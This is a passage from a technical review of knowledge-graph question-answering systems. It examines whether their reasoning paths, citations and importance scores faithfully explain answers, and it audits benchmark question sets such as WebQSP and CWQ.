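Suppose the search keeps only one path at a time. From "Best Actor Oscar" it follows *winner* and must choose between Colin Firth and Daniel Day-Lewis. If it keeps Firth, it reaches Hooper and never finds Spielberg. A beam of three paths would keep both actors, but an entity in Freebase can have hundreds of neighbors. Terrenzi and Ayvaz (2026) point out in *Delegate or Pay* that Think-on-Graph samples the entities whenever it finds twenty or more, so the correct answer can be dropped before it reaches the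 model.

The log of such a search is a built-in explanation of part of the process, because each choice determined which facts the model could see next. But the log doesn't show why the model preferred one relation to another, and the final answer is still free text. Park and colleagues separate retrieval errors, where the collected evidence lacks the answer, from reasoning errors, where the evidence includes the answer but the model gives a different one. They found high rates of both for Think-on-Graph on CWQ.

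Terrenzi and Ayvaz use a large language model to plan the search and a smaller "decision model" to do most of the reading and return a probability for each option. For the question about Inter Milan's coach, the decision model ranked the club's 199 relations, judged 73 manager records and kept three. It then selected Walter Mazzarri's, which began in 2013. The planning model received only short summaries of these results. The developers report accuracy comparable to a leading agent, Search-on-Graph, while the planning model reads a quarter to a sixth as many tokens. A reader who wants an explanation can check the recorded options and probabilities, but the decision model, which made the choice that settled the answer, writes no reasons.

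### Blocking tokens that leave the graph

Graph-constrained Reasoning, the 2025 system that guarantees valid paths, prepares its block before the model writes anything. Software collects every path of up to two steps from the entities in the question, writes each one out as text and stores the texts in a prefix tree, in which paths that begin alike share a branch. From "Best Actor Oscar", the toy graph gives this tree:

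```
Best Actor Oscar → winner
    ├─ Colin Firth → worked with → Tom Hooper
    └─ Daniel Day-Lewis → worked with → Steven Spielberg
```

While the model writes its path $w$, the system multiplies the probability of each token by a factor $C$, which is 1 if the token continues a branch of the tree and 0 if it does not:

$$P(w \mid q) = \prod_i P(w_i \mid q, w_1, \dots, w_{i-1})\; C(w_i \mid w_1, \dots, w_{i-1}).$$

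Suppose the model has followed the branch through Colin Firth to "worked with". The probability that it continues with "Steven Spielberg" is 0.7, and the probability for "Tom Hooper" is 0.2 (the numbers are invented). The block removes Spielberg, and the path ends at Hooper. The path is valid only because software blocked the more probable continuation, so it doesn't show what the model would have written by itself.

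The tree also ends before the nationality check, which would be the third step. In the full system, a model trained for the graph writes ten paths, each with a provisional answer. A general model such as GPT-4o-mini then reads them all and gives the final answer without any block. When Luo and colleagues removed the general model, precision (the share of returned answers that are right) fell from 80.0% to 58.0% on WebQSP and from 61.1% to 32.8% on CWQ. The general model evidently discards many wrong candidates, but the ten paths don't show how.

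The block also does not guarantee that a path is relevant. When asked which electorate the Australian politician Anna Bligh represented, the system wrote a valid path from Bligh through a government position to its jurisdiction, Queensland, and answered "Queensland". The correct answer is the district of South Brisbane. When asked who plays Ken Barlow in the television series *Coronation Street*, the system answered "Ken Barlow". The graph lacked the actor's name.

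Li and colleagues apply the block one triple at a time, to models without special training. Every triple the model writes must exist in the graph. The first must contain an entity from the question, and each later one must contain an entity already in the chain. For the Oscar question, the model could write the triple linking the award to Day-Lewis, then the one linking Day-Lewis to Spielberg, then the one giving Spielberg's nationality. The chain can therefore include the fact that the two-step tree leaves out. Between triples, the system lifts the block so that the model can comment and eventually answer. The model could still write in a comment that Hooper is American.

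On 4,843 questions with annotated reasoning paths, 11% to 20% of the triples written without the block broke the rules, depending on the model and the length of the question. With the block, none did. Overlap with the annotated triples improved much less, from F1 scores of 66–76 without the block to 69–80 with it. The block mostly replaced invalid triples with valid ones, many of which were not the ones the question called for.

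In both systems, the path comes before the answer, as in a chain of thought, so it can influence the answer. The path's source is well established, but whether the path caused the answer is as uncertain as it is for any other written reasoning.

### Letting the database answer

A formal query removes that uncertainty from the last step. For the Oscar question, a simplified query looks like this:

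```
SELECT ?director WHERE {
    BestActorOscar  winner       ?actor .
    ?actor          workedWith   ?director .
    ?director       nationality  American }
```

The database returns every value of `?director` that satisfies all three lines, which in the toy graph is only Spielberg. Because ordinary code produces the result, the query and the matching triples fully explain how the system got from the query to the answer, but not how it got from the question to the query. A query without the last line would still run and return both directors, each with a valid path through the graph.

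Luo and colleagues (2023) note that older systems of this kind often generate queries that can't run because of errors in syntax or meaning, and so produce no answer. QGG, a query-building system from 2020, answered 73.0% of WebQSP questions correctly but only 36.9% of those in CWQ.

Jwa and colleagues measured how often an executed query gives the right answer. Their program doesn't need a language model to choose the query. For "who did vladimir lenin marry?", it finds the ten most similar training questions, and each votes for its own chain of relations. If one chain wins at least 60% of the vote, the program follows it through the graph, in this case to Nadezhda Krupskaya. For CWQ, the program uses twenty questions and a threshold of 80%. On questions set aside in advance, when a chain passed the threshold and returned an answer, that answer was right 81.5% of the time on WebQSP and 62.1%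 on CWQ.

Precision rose to 89.8% and 95.9% when the program also required the query to return exactly one answer. This rule would reject the Oscar query that left out nationality, since it returns two names. However, only 17.6% of WebQSP questions and 4.9% of CWQ questions met both conditions. A practical system needs another way to answer the rest, usually a language model. Users of such a hybrid need to know which part produced an answer, because only the database's answers come with a complete derivation.

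### Looking facts up afterwards

A system can also use the graph after the model has answered. If the model's answer is "Steven Spielberg", software looks for the triples that link him to the Oscar and to the United States and displays them. If the answer is "Tom Hooper", the nationality check fails and the system can warn the user. This post-hoc justification may strongly support the answer, but it can't have caused it.

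A correct answer can fail the check because the graph is incomplete. For example, a graph without William Roache's name would not support the correct answer that he plays Ken Barlow. Passing the check may also be weak evidence that the cited facts support the answer. The agent built by Terrenzi and Ayvaz uses code for a final test, which requires every answer to appear in one of the facts it cites. The triple "Steven Spielberg, nationality, American" would pass this test for the Oscar question, although it doesn't mention the Oscar. The test also covers only the answer's link to the graph, while the benchmark scores a text answer that the planning model writes separately.

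Jwa and colleagues also tried a check that looks for contradictions among the facts in a prompt. It detected between 83% and 100% of the contradictions they planted. But it can test a fact only if another path connects the same two entities, and only 2.5% of the facts between named entities met that condition in the short lists of facts that their system selects for WebQSP and CWQ. When they replaced a needed fact in the graph before the system selected its evidence, both this check and the check that an answer follows from the facts almost always missed the error.

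### A model that labels its own sources

None of these systems show the reader which parts of an answer came from the graph. *KG-TRACES* is meant to solve this with source labels. The team trained a model with 7 billion weights to write these labels and to mark each step as effective or ineffective for reaching the answer. Since hardly any text with such labels exists, the team had a larger model, Qwen-72B, write the training examples. They gave it the question, some possibly useful paths and the correct answer, and had it write labeled reasoning that led to that answer.

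This method teaches a model to write sensible justifications. A manual check of 150 examples found 86% of the WebQSP reasoning and 83% of the CWQ reasoning sound and factually correct. But the larger model already had the answer when it wrote the reasoning, so the reasoning didn't have to produce it. The "effective" label is likewise the larger model's rating of a step, and nobody tested whether removing the step changed the answer.

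In the test on 300 questions, the judging model found support in the supplied paths for 81.0% of the claims labeled as coming from the graph and 26.0% of those labeled as inferred, so the labels help indicate which claims the paths support. Still, 331 of the 1,745 claims labeled as coming from the graph had no support in the paths. A reader who checked only the claims labeled "inferred" would have missed these, which were over a third of all the unsupported claims in the test.

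A version trained without the labels did slightly better when both versions worked from graph paths alone, scoring 88.1% against 87.1% on WebQSP and 68.1% against 65.6% on CWQ. The system's high scores are therefore not evidence that the labels work, though this result is no argument against the labels, since their purpose is to inform the reader.

### Published scores, old and new

*Ontology-Guided Evidence Path Inference for Multi-hop Knowledge Graph Question Answering* (2026) introduced OPI in June, and *Efficient LLM-based Subgraph Retrieval for Multi-Hop Knowledge Base Question Answering* (2026) introduced M-ER in October. Both systems retrieve evidence for a language model to read. ProgRAG, built by Park and colleagues, splits a question into smaller ones and searches the graph for each in turn.

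| System | Year | Stage | Measure | WebQSP (%) | CWQ (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QGG | 2020 | Query | Hits@1 | 73.0 | 36.9 |
| Reasoning on Graphs | 2023 | Prompt | Hits@1 | 85.7 | 62.6 |
| Think-on-Graph with GPT-4 | 2023 | Search | Hits@1 | 82.6 | 68.5 |
| Decoding on Graphs, easier selection of questions | 2024 | Writing | Hits@1 | 91.4 | 76.2 |
| Graph-constrained Reasoning with GPT-4o-mini | 2025 | Writing | Hit | 92.2 | 75.8 |
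| KG-TRACES | 2025 | Prompt | Hits@1 | 87.1 | 65.6 |
| ProgRAG with GPT-4o-mini | 2025 | Search | Hits@1 | 90.4 | 73.3 |
| OPI, better of two versions | 2026 | Prompt | Hits@1 | 92.3 | 76.5 |
| M-ER | 2026 | Prompt | Hits@1 | 78.9 | 73.5 |

Scores on CWQ have roughly doubled since 2020, and most of that gain came by 2025. The newest systems do not always score highest. M-ER, for example, scores lower on WebQSP than Reasoning on Graphs did three years earlier. The OPI paper reports gains of 4.6 and 8.9 points over the best previous results it lists, which implies those results were 87.7% and 67.6%. Graph-constrained Reasoning had already reported higher scores than those, though under the looser measure. The table also omits some strong competitors. The most accurate systems in Terrenzi and Ayvaz's comparison are search agents with extra training on graph questions, including Search-on-Graph-R1.

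Small differences between rows mean little. Li and colleagues kept only questions whose graph included the answer, which removed about a quarter of CWQ. Scores also depend on the underlying language model. *KG-TRACES* reports that Reasoning on Graphs, rebuilt with a different model of similar size, scored 80.3% and 50.7%, well below the published 85.7% and 62.6%. Every score also depends on reference answers, which can be wrong.

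### What a gain in accuracy says about an explanation

Comparing a system's results with and without the graph shows that the graph affects its answers. KG-TRACES answered 76.6% of WebQSP questions correctly without any paths and 87.1% with paths from the graph. It therefore answered at least 10.5% of the questions correctly only when the graph was available.

The same figures limit how often the paths can have been necessary. The two percentages add up to 163.7, so at least 63.7% of the questions must have been answered correctly both with and without the graph. That is at least 73% of the correct answers the system gave with the graph. In those cases, the user would see a path beside an answer that the model could have got right without one. On CWQ, where the scores were 56.5% and 65.6%, the same calculation gives at least a third. This doesn't prove that the model ignored the paths in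 those cases, since it might have read them without needing them. The model had also trained on Freebase paths, so some of the knowledge it uses when it isn't given a path probably comes from the graph.

High accuracy is also weak evidence that the stated path helped, since the facts in the prompt can account for most of it. Li and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B the same graph facts in three conditions. It got 87.6% of their WebQSP questions right when it answered without stating a path, 89.9% when it first wrote out a chain of triples, and 91.1% when invalid triples were also blocked. On CWQ, the figures were 67.1%, 72.1% and 75.6%. The chains helped more on CWQ, which has harder questions, but on both benchmarks the model reached most of its accuracy without stating a path.

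A system can also answer correctly without retrieving all the expected facts. Park and colleagues compared the relations that ProgRAG retrieved for CWQ with those in the reference queries. ProgRAG retrieved all the reference relations for 65% of the questions but answered more than 73% correctly, so it answered at least 8% of the questions correctly without the full set. Some of these answers may come from an equally good route through the graph and others from the model's memory. The accuracy score is the same in either case, which is a good reason to report grounding separately.

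Using a knowledge graph sometimes makes answers worse. In a medical test where a language model graded the answers, KG-TRACES scored 0.80 out of 1 without a graph and 0.75 with paths from a medical knowledge graph. The team suspects that the graph was incomplete and that some paths were not useful. Those paths were still valid, and a user could have checked every step.

Li and colleagues removed questions for which the graph had no plausible answer, partly because they noticed that models answered them from what they had learned in training. A system that prints a valid chain before every answer would print one in those cases too, even though the answer did not come from the graph.

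## Intervention experiments: does the answer depend on the graph facts shown?

When a graph search fails, many systems let the language model answer from memory, and benchmarks score that answer the same as one from the graph. Developers can tell the two apart by recording which part of the system produced each answer. But if a language model writes the final answer, this record isn't enough, and researchers have to change the graph and ask the question again to see whether the answer changes.

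### A score for where answers come from

Liu and colleagues turn such a record into a score, the Knowledge-Grounded Rate (KGR). A question gets a weight of 1 if a query run on the graph produced the final answer. It gets 0.5 if the graph supplied only part of the result, such as a list of candidates, and the model completed it. If the answer came from the model's parametric knowledge alone, the weight is 0. For $N$ questions, with $a_i$ as the source of the $i$-th answer, the rate is the average weight:

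$$\text{KGR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} w(a_i).$$

Suppose a system answers ten questions, five by graph query, three by choosing among candidates from the graph and two from memory. Its rate is $(5 \times 1 + 3 \times 0.5 + 2 \times 0)/10 = 0.65$, or 65%. A second system that answers three by query and seven by choosing among candidates also scores 65%. They tie only because partial grounding counts for exactly half, a weight that is chosen rather than measured. With a weight of 0.25, the first system would score higher than the second (57.5% to 47.5%), and with 0.75 it would score lower (72.5% to 82.5%). Publishing the three counts for each system would avoid the problem.

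The rate measures whether an answer comes from the graph, not whether it is correct. If the model overlooks "American" in the Oscar question, the query returns both Hooper and Spielberg, and this half-wrong answer gets full weight, while a correct answer from memory gets none. Liu and colleagues also multiply the rate by F1 to get a combined score, but this score doesn't show whether the answers from the graph are the correct ones. If half of a system's answers come from the graph and half of its answers are correct, the combined score is 25% whether the correct answers come from the graph or from memory.

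Liu and colleagues compared their system, Compositional Chain-of-Relations, with Think-on-Graph and with Plan-on-Graph, a similar search system that plans its route and corrects itself. All three used GPT-4.1-mini.

| System | KGR on WebQSP (%) | KGR on CWQ (%) | F1 on CWQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think-on-Graph | 56.5 | 30.3 | 41.2 |
| Plan-on-Graph | 63.3 | 37.1 | 42.2 |
| Compositional Chain-of-Relations | 90.4 | 69.1 | 57.8 |

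The two older systems keep only a few entities at each step. In the Oscar example, 97 actors have won the prize, so a search that keeps three of them loses every director who worked only with the other 94. Some entities also lack a readable name, and a model given only "m.0f4vbz" can't identify the actor Adrien Brody.

Compositional Chain-of-Relations has the model choose relations instead of entities. For the Oscar question, the main chain finds candidates and the second chain checks nationality. The database runs both chains, following the main one from all 97 winners at once. If the system can't build the main chain, the model answers from memory, so building that chain more reliably means fewer scores of 0. If it can't build the second chain, the model filters the candidates from memory, so each time the system does build it, a score of 0.5 becomes a 1.

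One test question is which team with the fight song "Bow Down to Washington" Nate Robinson played for. The main chain found eight teams, and the second chain kept the one with that song, Washington Huskies football. The two older systems called the language model 30 and 32 times, then stopped using the graph and answered from what the model had learned in training. Their answer was "University of Washington", which is the school, not the team.

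Without the second chain, the rate on CWQ fell from 69.1% to 49.8%. Part of this drop follows from how the rate is defined. Of the 3,520 questions, 2,266 contain a constraint, and none of these can score more than 0.5 if the model always has to apply the constraint itself. In that case, even a system that never fails can't exceed about 68%. But F1, which doesn't depend on the weights, also fell, from 57.8 to 52.0, so the second chain does improve the answers.

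Grounding can also improve much more than accuracy. On 500 CWQ questions with constraints, replacing GPT-4.1-mini with the newer GPT-5.4-mini raised the grounding rate from 61.9% to 77.3%, but F1 only from 62.3 to 65.1. The older model may have already gotten many of the newly grounded answers right with the help of memory.

The record shows what happened in the last step only for answers with full weight, which the database computed. For an answer with a weight of 0.5, it doesn't show how much the graph's candidates influenced the model.

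### Removing facts and asking again

*KGRAG-Ex* (Balanos, Chasanis and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model's answers to four-option medical exam questions depend on the graph facts it is shown. A language model first extracted a graph of about 53,000 entities from medical articles. For each question, the system finds the shortest path in the graph between the entities mentioned, turns it into text and gives it to the model. It then removes one entity, relation or triple from the path and asks the model the question again.

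The main example is about a baby whose lungs were underdeveloped because missing kidneys had left too little amniotic fluid. The question is whether to classify this as an association, a dysplasia, a sequence or a syndrome. The path connected the lung condition to the lack of fluid through high blood pressure in the newborn's lungs. With the full path, the model chose "association". It chose "sequence" when the system removed the high blood pressure from the path, and also when the system removed only the relation between the high blood pressure and the lack of fluid. The system therefore told the user that the high blood pressure was the most important condition for answering the question.

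That explanation correctly identifies the most influential item on the path, but a user could easily misread it. The item had pushed the model away from the correct answer, "sequence", which is the standard medical term for such a chain of causes. Oddly, removing only the relation from the last triple changed the answer, but removing the whole triple left it as "association". A path with a missing relation is broken text, and the model may have reacted to the break.

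Removing whole triples had the strongest effect in 57 of 128 cases from one set of exam questions and in 23 of 37 from another. The counts for the three kinds of removal add up to these totals, so they rank the kinds against each other but don't show how often a removal left the answer unchanged. The method needs fairly few model calls, about 20 per question, compared with more than 60 for RAG-Ex, which removes bits of the retrieved text.

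With multiple-choice questions, it is obvious whether an answer has changed. For answers in free text, Li, Bladinieres and colleagues (2026), in *XGRAG*, measure how much the wording changes. If $a_0$ is the answer with the full set of retrieved facts and $a_p$ is the answer without component $p$ (an entity or a relation), the importance of $p$ is

$$\text{Imp}(p) = 1 - \text{sim}(a_0, a_p),$$

where the similarity is 1 for identical answers. Software computes it by converting both answers into lists of numbers and comparing the lists. This is a rough guide to whether the answer itself has changed. "The director is Tom Hooper" is worded almost like "The director is Steven Spielberg", so the change might look small even though the answer is completely different.

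XGRAG then divides every score by the highest score for that question, so the top component always gets 1. This can mislead when the model already knows the answer. Suppose the model names Spielberg whichever fact is removed, but removing one fact changes the wording slightly, for an importance of 0.02, and removing another gives 0.01. After the division, the two facts score 1 and 0.5. The first fact would appear to have dominated the answer, even though no removal changed the name. Showing the undivided scores as well would prevent this.

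Like leave-one-out, removing one component at a time gives no credit to facts that duplicate each other. Zehtabi Sabeti Moghaddam, Dehghani and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Knowledge Graph Retrieval-Augmented Generation (KG-RAG) with KG-SMILE*, remove random groups of triples instead. They make 20 altered versions of the graph, measure how similar each new answer is to the original, and fit a linear formula to the results. In simplified form it is

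$$S \approx \beta_0 + \sum_j \beta_j z_j,$$

where $S$ is the similarity and $z_j$ is 1 if triple $j$ is still in the graph and 0 if it is gone. The coefficient $\beta_j$ is the triple's score.

Suppose either of two triples is enough to produce the original answer, so the similarity drops from 1 to 0.2 only when both are missing. If we fit the formula to all four combinations (both, only the first, only the second, neither), each triple gets 0.4. The pair now receives credit, but a sum can't represent the fact that either one is enough. The formula predicts an impossible similarity of 1.2 for the full graph.

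### Checking the importance scores

XGRAG reports a 14.81% improvement in explanation quality over RAG-Ex. This is the relative gain from an F1 score of 0.54 for removing single words to 0.62 for removing entities. Removing relations scored 0.52, which is better than removing whole sentences (0.34), the intended comparison, but not better than removing words. In the top tenth of the ranking, removing relations was also less precise than removing sentences (0.22 against 0.35). This weakens the result for reasoning paths, because each step of a path is a relation. Removing the entity "Steven Spielberg" deletes every fact about him at once, so it can't show which of those facts mattered.

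A bigger problem is that the team counted a component as important if it resembled the answer, because they had no record of what caused each answer. In one example, from a children's story, the question is what Lucie and Mrs. Tiggy-Winkle set off to do, and the answer is to wash clothes. An entity called "Clothes" would count as important, as would the fact that Mrs. Tiggy-Winkle is a washerwoman, whether or not the model used either.

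In the Oscar example, any triple that contains Spielberg's name would resemble the answer, in both the recall run and the reading run. The triple that links the prize to Daniel Day-Lewis would resemble it much less, although the search can't reach Spielberg without it. A method that correctly identified this triple as a cause could score lower as a result. The 14.81% therefore measures better agreement with a list of components that resemble the answer, which is not evidence of greater faithfulness. Li and colleagues acknowledge that relying on similarity may introduce bias, and they recommend human labels for future work, but human labelers can't see what the model used either.

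Zehtabi Sabeti Moghaddam and colleagues compared their scores with the entities that should stand out for each of ten questions on diabetes and related biology. They report the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a relevant entity scores higher than an irrelevant one, so guessing gives 0.5. The average AUC was 0.878 when the software always took the most probable token and 0.744 when it sampled tokens according to their probabilities. Ten questions is a small sample, and the labels also mark which entities are relevant to the question rather than which ones the model used.

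The same paper reports a result for "faithfulness", but defines it as the correlation between these AUC scores and the language model's accuracy on outside benchmarks. A model can be accurate without its explanations being faithful, so this doesn't test faithfulness in the usual sense. The text also gives correlations of 0.933 and 0.070 for the two settings, while the table gives 0.976 and 0.846. The formula's near-perfect fit is weak evidence for it. Its squared errors are around $10^{-31}$, no bigger than a computer's rounding errors, which usually means the formula has enough adjustable numbers to reproduce any 20 results exactly.

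A sounder check would use cases where the cause is known, such as the pairs of models that Zaman and Srivastava created by planting different false facts.

### When removing a true fact changes nothing

Suppose we delete the triple that gives Spielberg's nationality. The probability the model gives "Steven Spielberg" falls only from 0.90 to 0.86 (the numbers are invented), because the model's weights also link him to the United States. The model outputs the same name both times, so the similarity of the two answers is 1 and the triple's importance is $1 - 1 = 0$.

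The deleted triple was true, and without it a reader of the path can't verify that Spielberg meets the condition in the question. Its score of zero means only that this answer would have been the same without it. A developer who used the scores to trim the path would delete a step that the reader needs.

The zero doesn't prove that the model didn't use the triple, either. It may have taken the nationality from the triple in the first run and from its weights in the second. Removing triples in groups doesn't help, because the fact remains in the weights even when the graph is empty. Such cases are probably common on the standard benchmarks, where KG-TRACES answered more than three-quarters of the WebQSP questions without any path. Measuring probabilities instead of the final text would at least show the drop from 0.90 to 0.86.

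### Replacing true facts with false ones

Replacing a fact with a false one can distinguish cases that removing the fact can't. The table shows what we should expect from three kinds of model when we change the nationalities in the toy graph.

| Change to the graph | Model that depends on the triples | Model that depends on memory | Model that reads the triples, with memory as a backup |
|---|---|---|---|
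| Remove both nationalities | Both directors, or no answer | Spielberg | Spielberg |
| Swap the nationalities | Hooper | Spielberg | Hooper |

The last two models look the same after the removal, and only the swap distinguishes them. However, "Hooper" isn't necessarily the answer a user wants. If the graph contained this error by accident, a model that still answered "Spielberg" would be more helpful.

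Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder (2025), in *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning?*, tested how well models use premises that don't match their stored knowledge. They gave GPT-4o and GPT-5 a premise in the prompt and asked a yes-or-no question, so guessing would score 50%.

| Premise | Example | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees with memory | Heavy rain causes flooding. Does it cause damage to infrastructure? | 90% or better |
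| Adds something new | Heavy rain causes Timmy to eat vegetables. Does it improve his health? | 60–75% |
| Contradicts memory | Heavy rain causes deserts to expand. Does it help cacti grow? | Close to 50% |

These questions are harder than the Oscar question with swapped nationalities, where all the facts are in the prompt. Here the model must accept the premise and combine it with a remembered fact, such as that vegetables are healthy, and it can go wrong at either step. Yamin and colleagues say that models often fall back entirely on memory, but they also describe the answers to contradictory premises as wavering between the stored fact and the supplied one. The second description fits the result better, because when memory and premise lead to opposite answers, a model that always followed memory would score close to 0%, not 50%.

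Training GPT-4o on 160 further examples raised its accuracy to about 90% on premises that added something new, but helped only slightly with contradictions. Yamin and colleagues suspect that commercial models resist false premises partly because developers train them to be factual. To exclude this influence, they also trained small models from scratch on an artificial knowledge graph. Simple further training often failed to teach these models to work with altered facts and often damaged the facts they had already stored.

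Noonan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Evolving Structured Knowledge and Reasoning in Language Models*, changed the stored facts. Their system, KBevo, trains a small model to extract triples from documents and to look them up when answering questions. While writing its reasoning, the model names an entity and a relation, and software inserts the stored value into the text. The team tested it on 1,000 questions that each need several facts. They used false facts for 100 of the questions in one condition and for 356 in another, and changed the expected answers to match.

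After these edits, KBevo answered considerably more questions as expected than Search-R1, a system trained to search ordinary text, whose passages contained the same false facts. This held for models with 1.7 and 4 billion weights, and is good evidence that people can change such a system's answers by editing its database. But the scores cover all 1,000 questions, and even in the larger test 644 of them kept their true facts. A system that answered 60% of the unedited questions and ignored every edit would still score about 39%. KBevo also had an easier task, because its database contained only the triples needed for the questions, while Search-R1 had to find the facts in longer passages. This may explain part of KBevo's lead.

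The KBevo experiments also showed that a model doesn't automatically rely on lookups. When training skipped the worked examples and began with reinforcement learning, the model stopped using the database and answered from memory. With the full training, a judging model rated 55% of sampled answers as resting entirely on looked-up facts, compared with 48% before the reinforcement learning. The judge could see only whether the lookups supported an answer, so some of that 55% may have come from memory.

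*When to Trust* (Ren, Li and colleagues, 2026) addresses graph-based systems that are often too confident in wrong answers. Its "counterfactual" test leaves the retrieved facts unchanged. It tells the model to assume that its first answer was wrong, either because the facts were poor or because it used them badly, and has it answer again. An answer that stays the same may deserve more confidence, but a model could keep answering "Spielberg" just as firmly from memory as from the retrieved facts.

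### Correct citations that follow planted words

Wallat and colleagues list two conditions that a faithful citation should meet. Changing the relevant information in the cited document should make the model change its answer or rely on other evidence. Adding irrelevant material should not change the citation as long as the answer stays the same. Swapping nationalities in a graph tests the first condition, and Wallat and colleagues tested the second with documents.

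Wallat and colleagues used Command R+, a model with 104 billion weights that its developer, Cohere, trained to answer with citations. In its standard procedure, the model first writes an answer without citations and then a version with them, so some citations may play no part in producing the answer. Wallat and colleagues copied cited statements into other documents and asked again, as Khan and Bhuyan did later. The statements were typically two to four tokens long, such as "Emperor penguin".

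| Where they planted the statement | Share of cases in which the model cited that document |
|---|---|
| A random document | 12% |
| A document the model had judged relevant but not cited | 57% |
| A document the model had cited for something else | 55% |

The paper's headline figure of 57% therefore applies to statements planted in one kind of document, not to all the model's citations. Answers could also be compared only when the new one repeated the earlier statement, which happened in 63% to 70% of cases.

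The 12% is the cleanest result. In 116 of 936 cases, a few meaningless words were enough to get a random document cited, and it had no other reason to be cited. The higher figures are harder to interpret because those documents dealt with the topic of the question, so the model may have used them for its answer. Wallat and colleagues also caution that the test assumes the extra words don't change how the model arrives at its answer, which they couldn't check without looking inside the network.

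The same test would work on a graph. A researcher could add a triple that contains Spielberg's name but is unrelated to the Oscar, such as one giving his place of birth, and ask the question again. If the answer stayed the same but the stated path now ran through his birthplace, the model would have selected the path because it contained the name.

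## Audits of the graphs and the question sets

One wrong triple in the toy graph is enough to give a false answer a perfect path. If the database lists Tom Hooper as American, the query for American directors returns both Hooper and Spielberg, and the system can show this path for Hooper:

Best Actor Oscar → *winner* → Colin Firth → *worked with* → Tom Hooper → *nationality* → American

The answer is false even though every step exists in the graph and the database computed the answer from that path. A benchmark might even count it as correct, since the people who build question sets often get the reference answers by querying the same graph.

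### A hand check of 16 question sets

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing and Addressing Pitfalls in KG-RAG Datasets*, inspected more than 1,000 questions from 16 sets by hand. Two annotators reviewed each question independently and settled disagreements by discussion. They checked whether the reference answer was right, the question was clear and, where the set included a database query, the query matched the question.

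| Question set | Questions inspected | Judged correct (%) |
|---|---|---|
| WebQSP | 100 | 52.00 |
| CWQ | 300 | 49.33 |
| MetaQA | 60 | 20.00 |
| GrailQA | 60 | 30.00 |
| Dynamic-KGQA | 60 | 45.00 |
| QALD-9-Plus | 60 | 63.33 |
| FreeBaseQA | 60 | 98.67 |

The average over all the sets was 57%. With samples this small, the true rate could plausibly be from 42% to 62% for WebQSP and from 44% to 55% for CWQ. The paper gives MetaQA's score as 20% in its table and 25% in its text. It also reports a figure of 98.67%, which no count out of 60 can produce.

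Some reference answers are plainly wrong. For "Where did Andy Murray start playing tennis?", WebQSP gives 2005. Others are out of date, such as one that names Ollanta Humala, who left office in 2016, as the current president of Peru. Others are incomplete, such as one set that lists the lion as a supporter of the British coat of arms but omits the unicorn.

The questions can also be flawed. WebQSP includes a question about what George Wilson does for a living, without specifying which George Wilson, and another about what to do in Atlanta today with kids. FreeBaseQA's questions are clear, but so easy that GPT-4o answered 90% of them without a graph. Strict matching adds further errors. For example, it may reject "Mobile, Alabama" as the answer to where JaMarcus Russell is from, because the reference answer is "Mobile".

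The 48% of WebQSP questions that failed the inspection therefore include poor questions as well as wrong answers. Even so, the published scores look odd beside that figure. Graph-constrained Reasoning scored 92.2% on WebQSP. If only 52% of the questions are sound, the system must have matched the reference on at least

$$\frac{92.2 - 52}{100 - 52} \approx 84\%$$

of the faulty ones. The figure is still about 80% if the true share of sound questions is 62%. Some of these matches are legitimate, since a right answer can match an incomplete list. But a system can also match an outdated answer by reading it from the same old graph, while a model that names Peru's current president loses the point. High scores on WebQSP are thus better evidence of agreement with an old copy of Freebase than of true answers. Zhang and colleagues did not score the older systems again on corrected questions, so we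 can't tell how the rankings would change.

### A replacement, and what it shows about retrieval

The team built a replacement, KGQAGen-10k, from Wikidata, a collaborative database that is still maintained. GPT-4.1 starts from the triples around one entity and has more added until they support a question of at least two steps. It then writes the question, the answer, the supporting triples and a query. Software runs the query, which a smaller model can try to repair up to three times, and keeps the question only if the result matches the answer. This check removed about 30% of the 15,451 drafts, leaving 10,787 questions. Annotators judged 289 of 300 sampled questions correct (96.3%).

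| System | Accuracy, strict match (%) | Accuracy, match by meaning (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without a graph | 45.3 | 54.2 |
| GPT-4.1 without a graph | 47.4 | 57.0 |
| Graph-constrained Reasoning with GPT-4o | 49.4 | 59.0 |
| Think-on-Graph with GPT-4o | 49.7 | 59.9 |
| Plan-on-Graph with GPT-4o | 50.7 | 60.2 |
| GPT-4o given the supporting triples | 82.5 | 84.9 |

The three graph systems beat GPT-4o alone by only 4 to 6 points, whereas giving GPT-4o the right triples added more than 30. So on cleaner questions, these systems often failed to find the facts they needed. Zhang and colleagues concede that the query check compares answers with Wikidata, so a wrong nationality in Wikidata would pass.

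Repairing a question set can greatly change a system's score. Fitch (2026), in *Natural Language Knowledge Graph Query Execution*, tested one system on two versions of DBLP-QuAD, a set of questions about a computer science bibliography. Its F1 was 17.5 out of 100 on version 2.0 and 79.0 on the repaired version 3.1. In the old version, 998 of the 1,000 reference queries cut off the list of results, nearly always at ten, and 723 of them did so without fixing an order, so the results they kept were arbitrary. If a question has 200 right answers and the reference keeps ten, a system that returns all 200 gets a precision of 5% and an F1 of about 10.

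Fitch attributes most of the gap to these references. But version 3.1 also has rewritten questions, 266 of which now include the exact identifier of the entity they ask about, so some of the gain may come from easier questions. Other sets have simpler defects. *GGC* (2026), which presents a method for correcting queries, reports that 43 of the reference queries for 513 questions in the SciQA set would not run in its setup.

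### The same questions on a larger graph

Question sets often come with a graph that their makers have already trimmed to the relevant facts. Hernandez, Diaz and colleagues (2026), in *How Benchmark Graph Construction Shapes Multi-Hop KG Navigation*, measured how much this trimming helps. They replaced only the trimmed graphs of PathQuestion and PathQuestion-Large, two sets from 2018, with the larger source graphs that the sets' makers had also released. The questions, starting entities, reference answers and annotated paths stayed the same. The number of triples rose from 3,377 to 375,444 for PathQuestion and from 5,597 to 831,940 for PathQuestion-Large.

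They then had several programs walk each graph for three steps. The table shows how often each one ended at a reference answer.

| Program | PathQuestion, trimmed (%) | PathQuestion, source (%) | Large, trimmed (%) | Large, source (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random walk | 17.5 | 6.8 | 54.1 | 7.8 |
| Qwen3 8B, without special training | 63.9 | 31.4 | 81.2 | 30.5 |
| MINERVA, trained to walk each graph | 83.5 | 54.8 | 94.1 | 83.0 |

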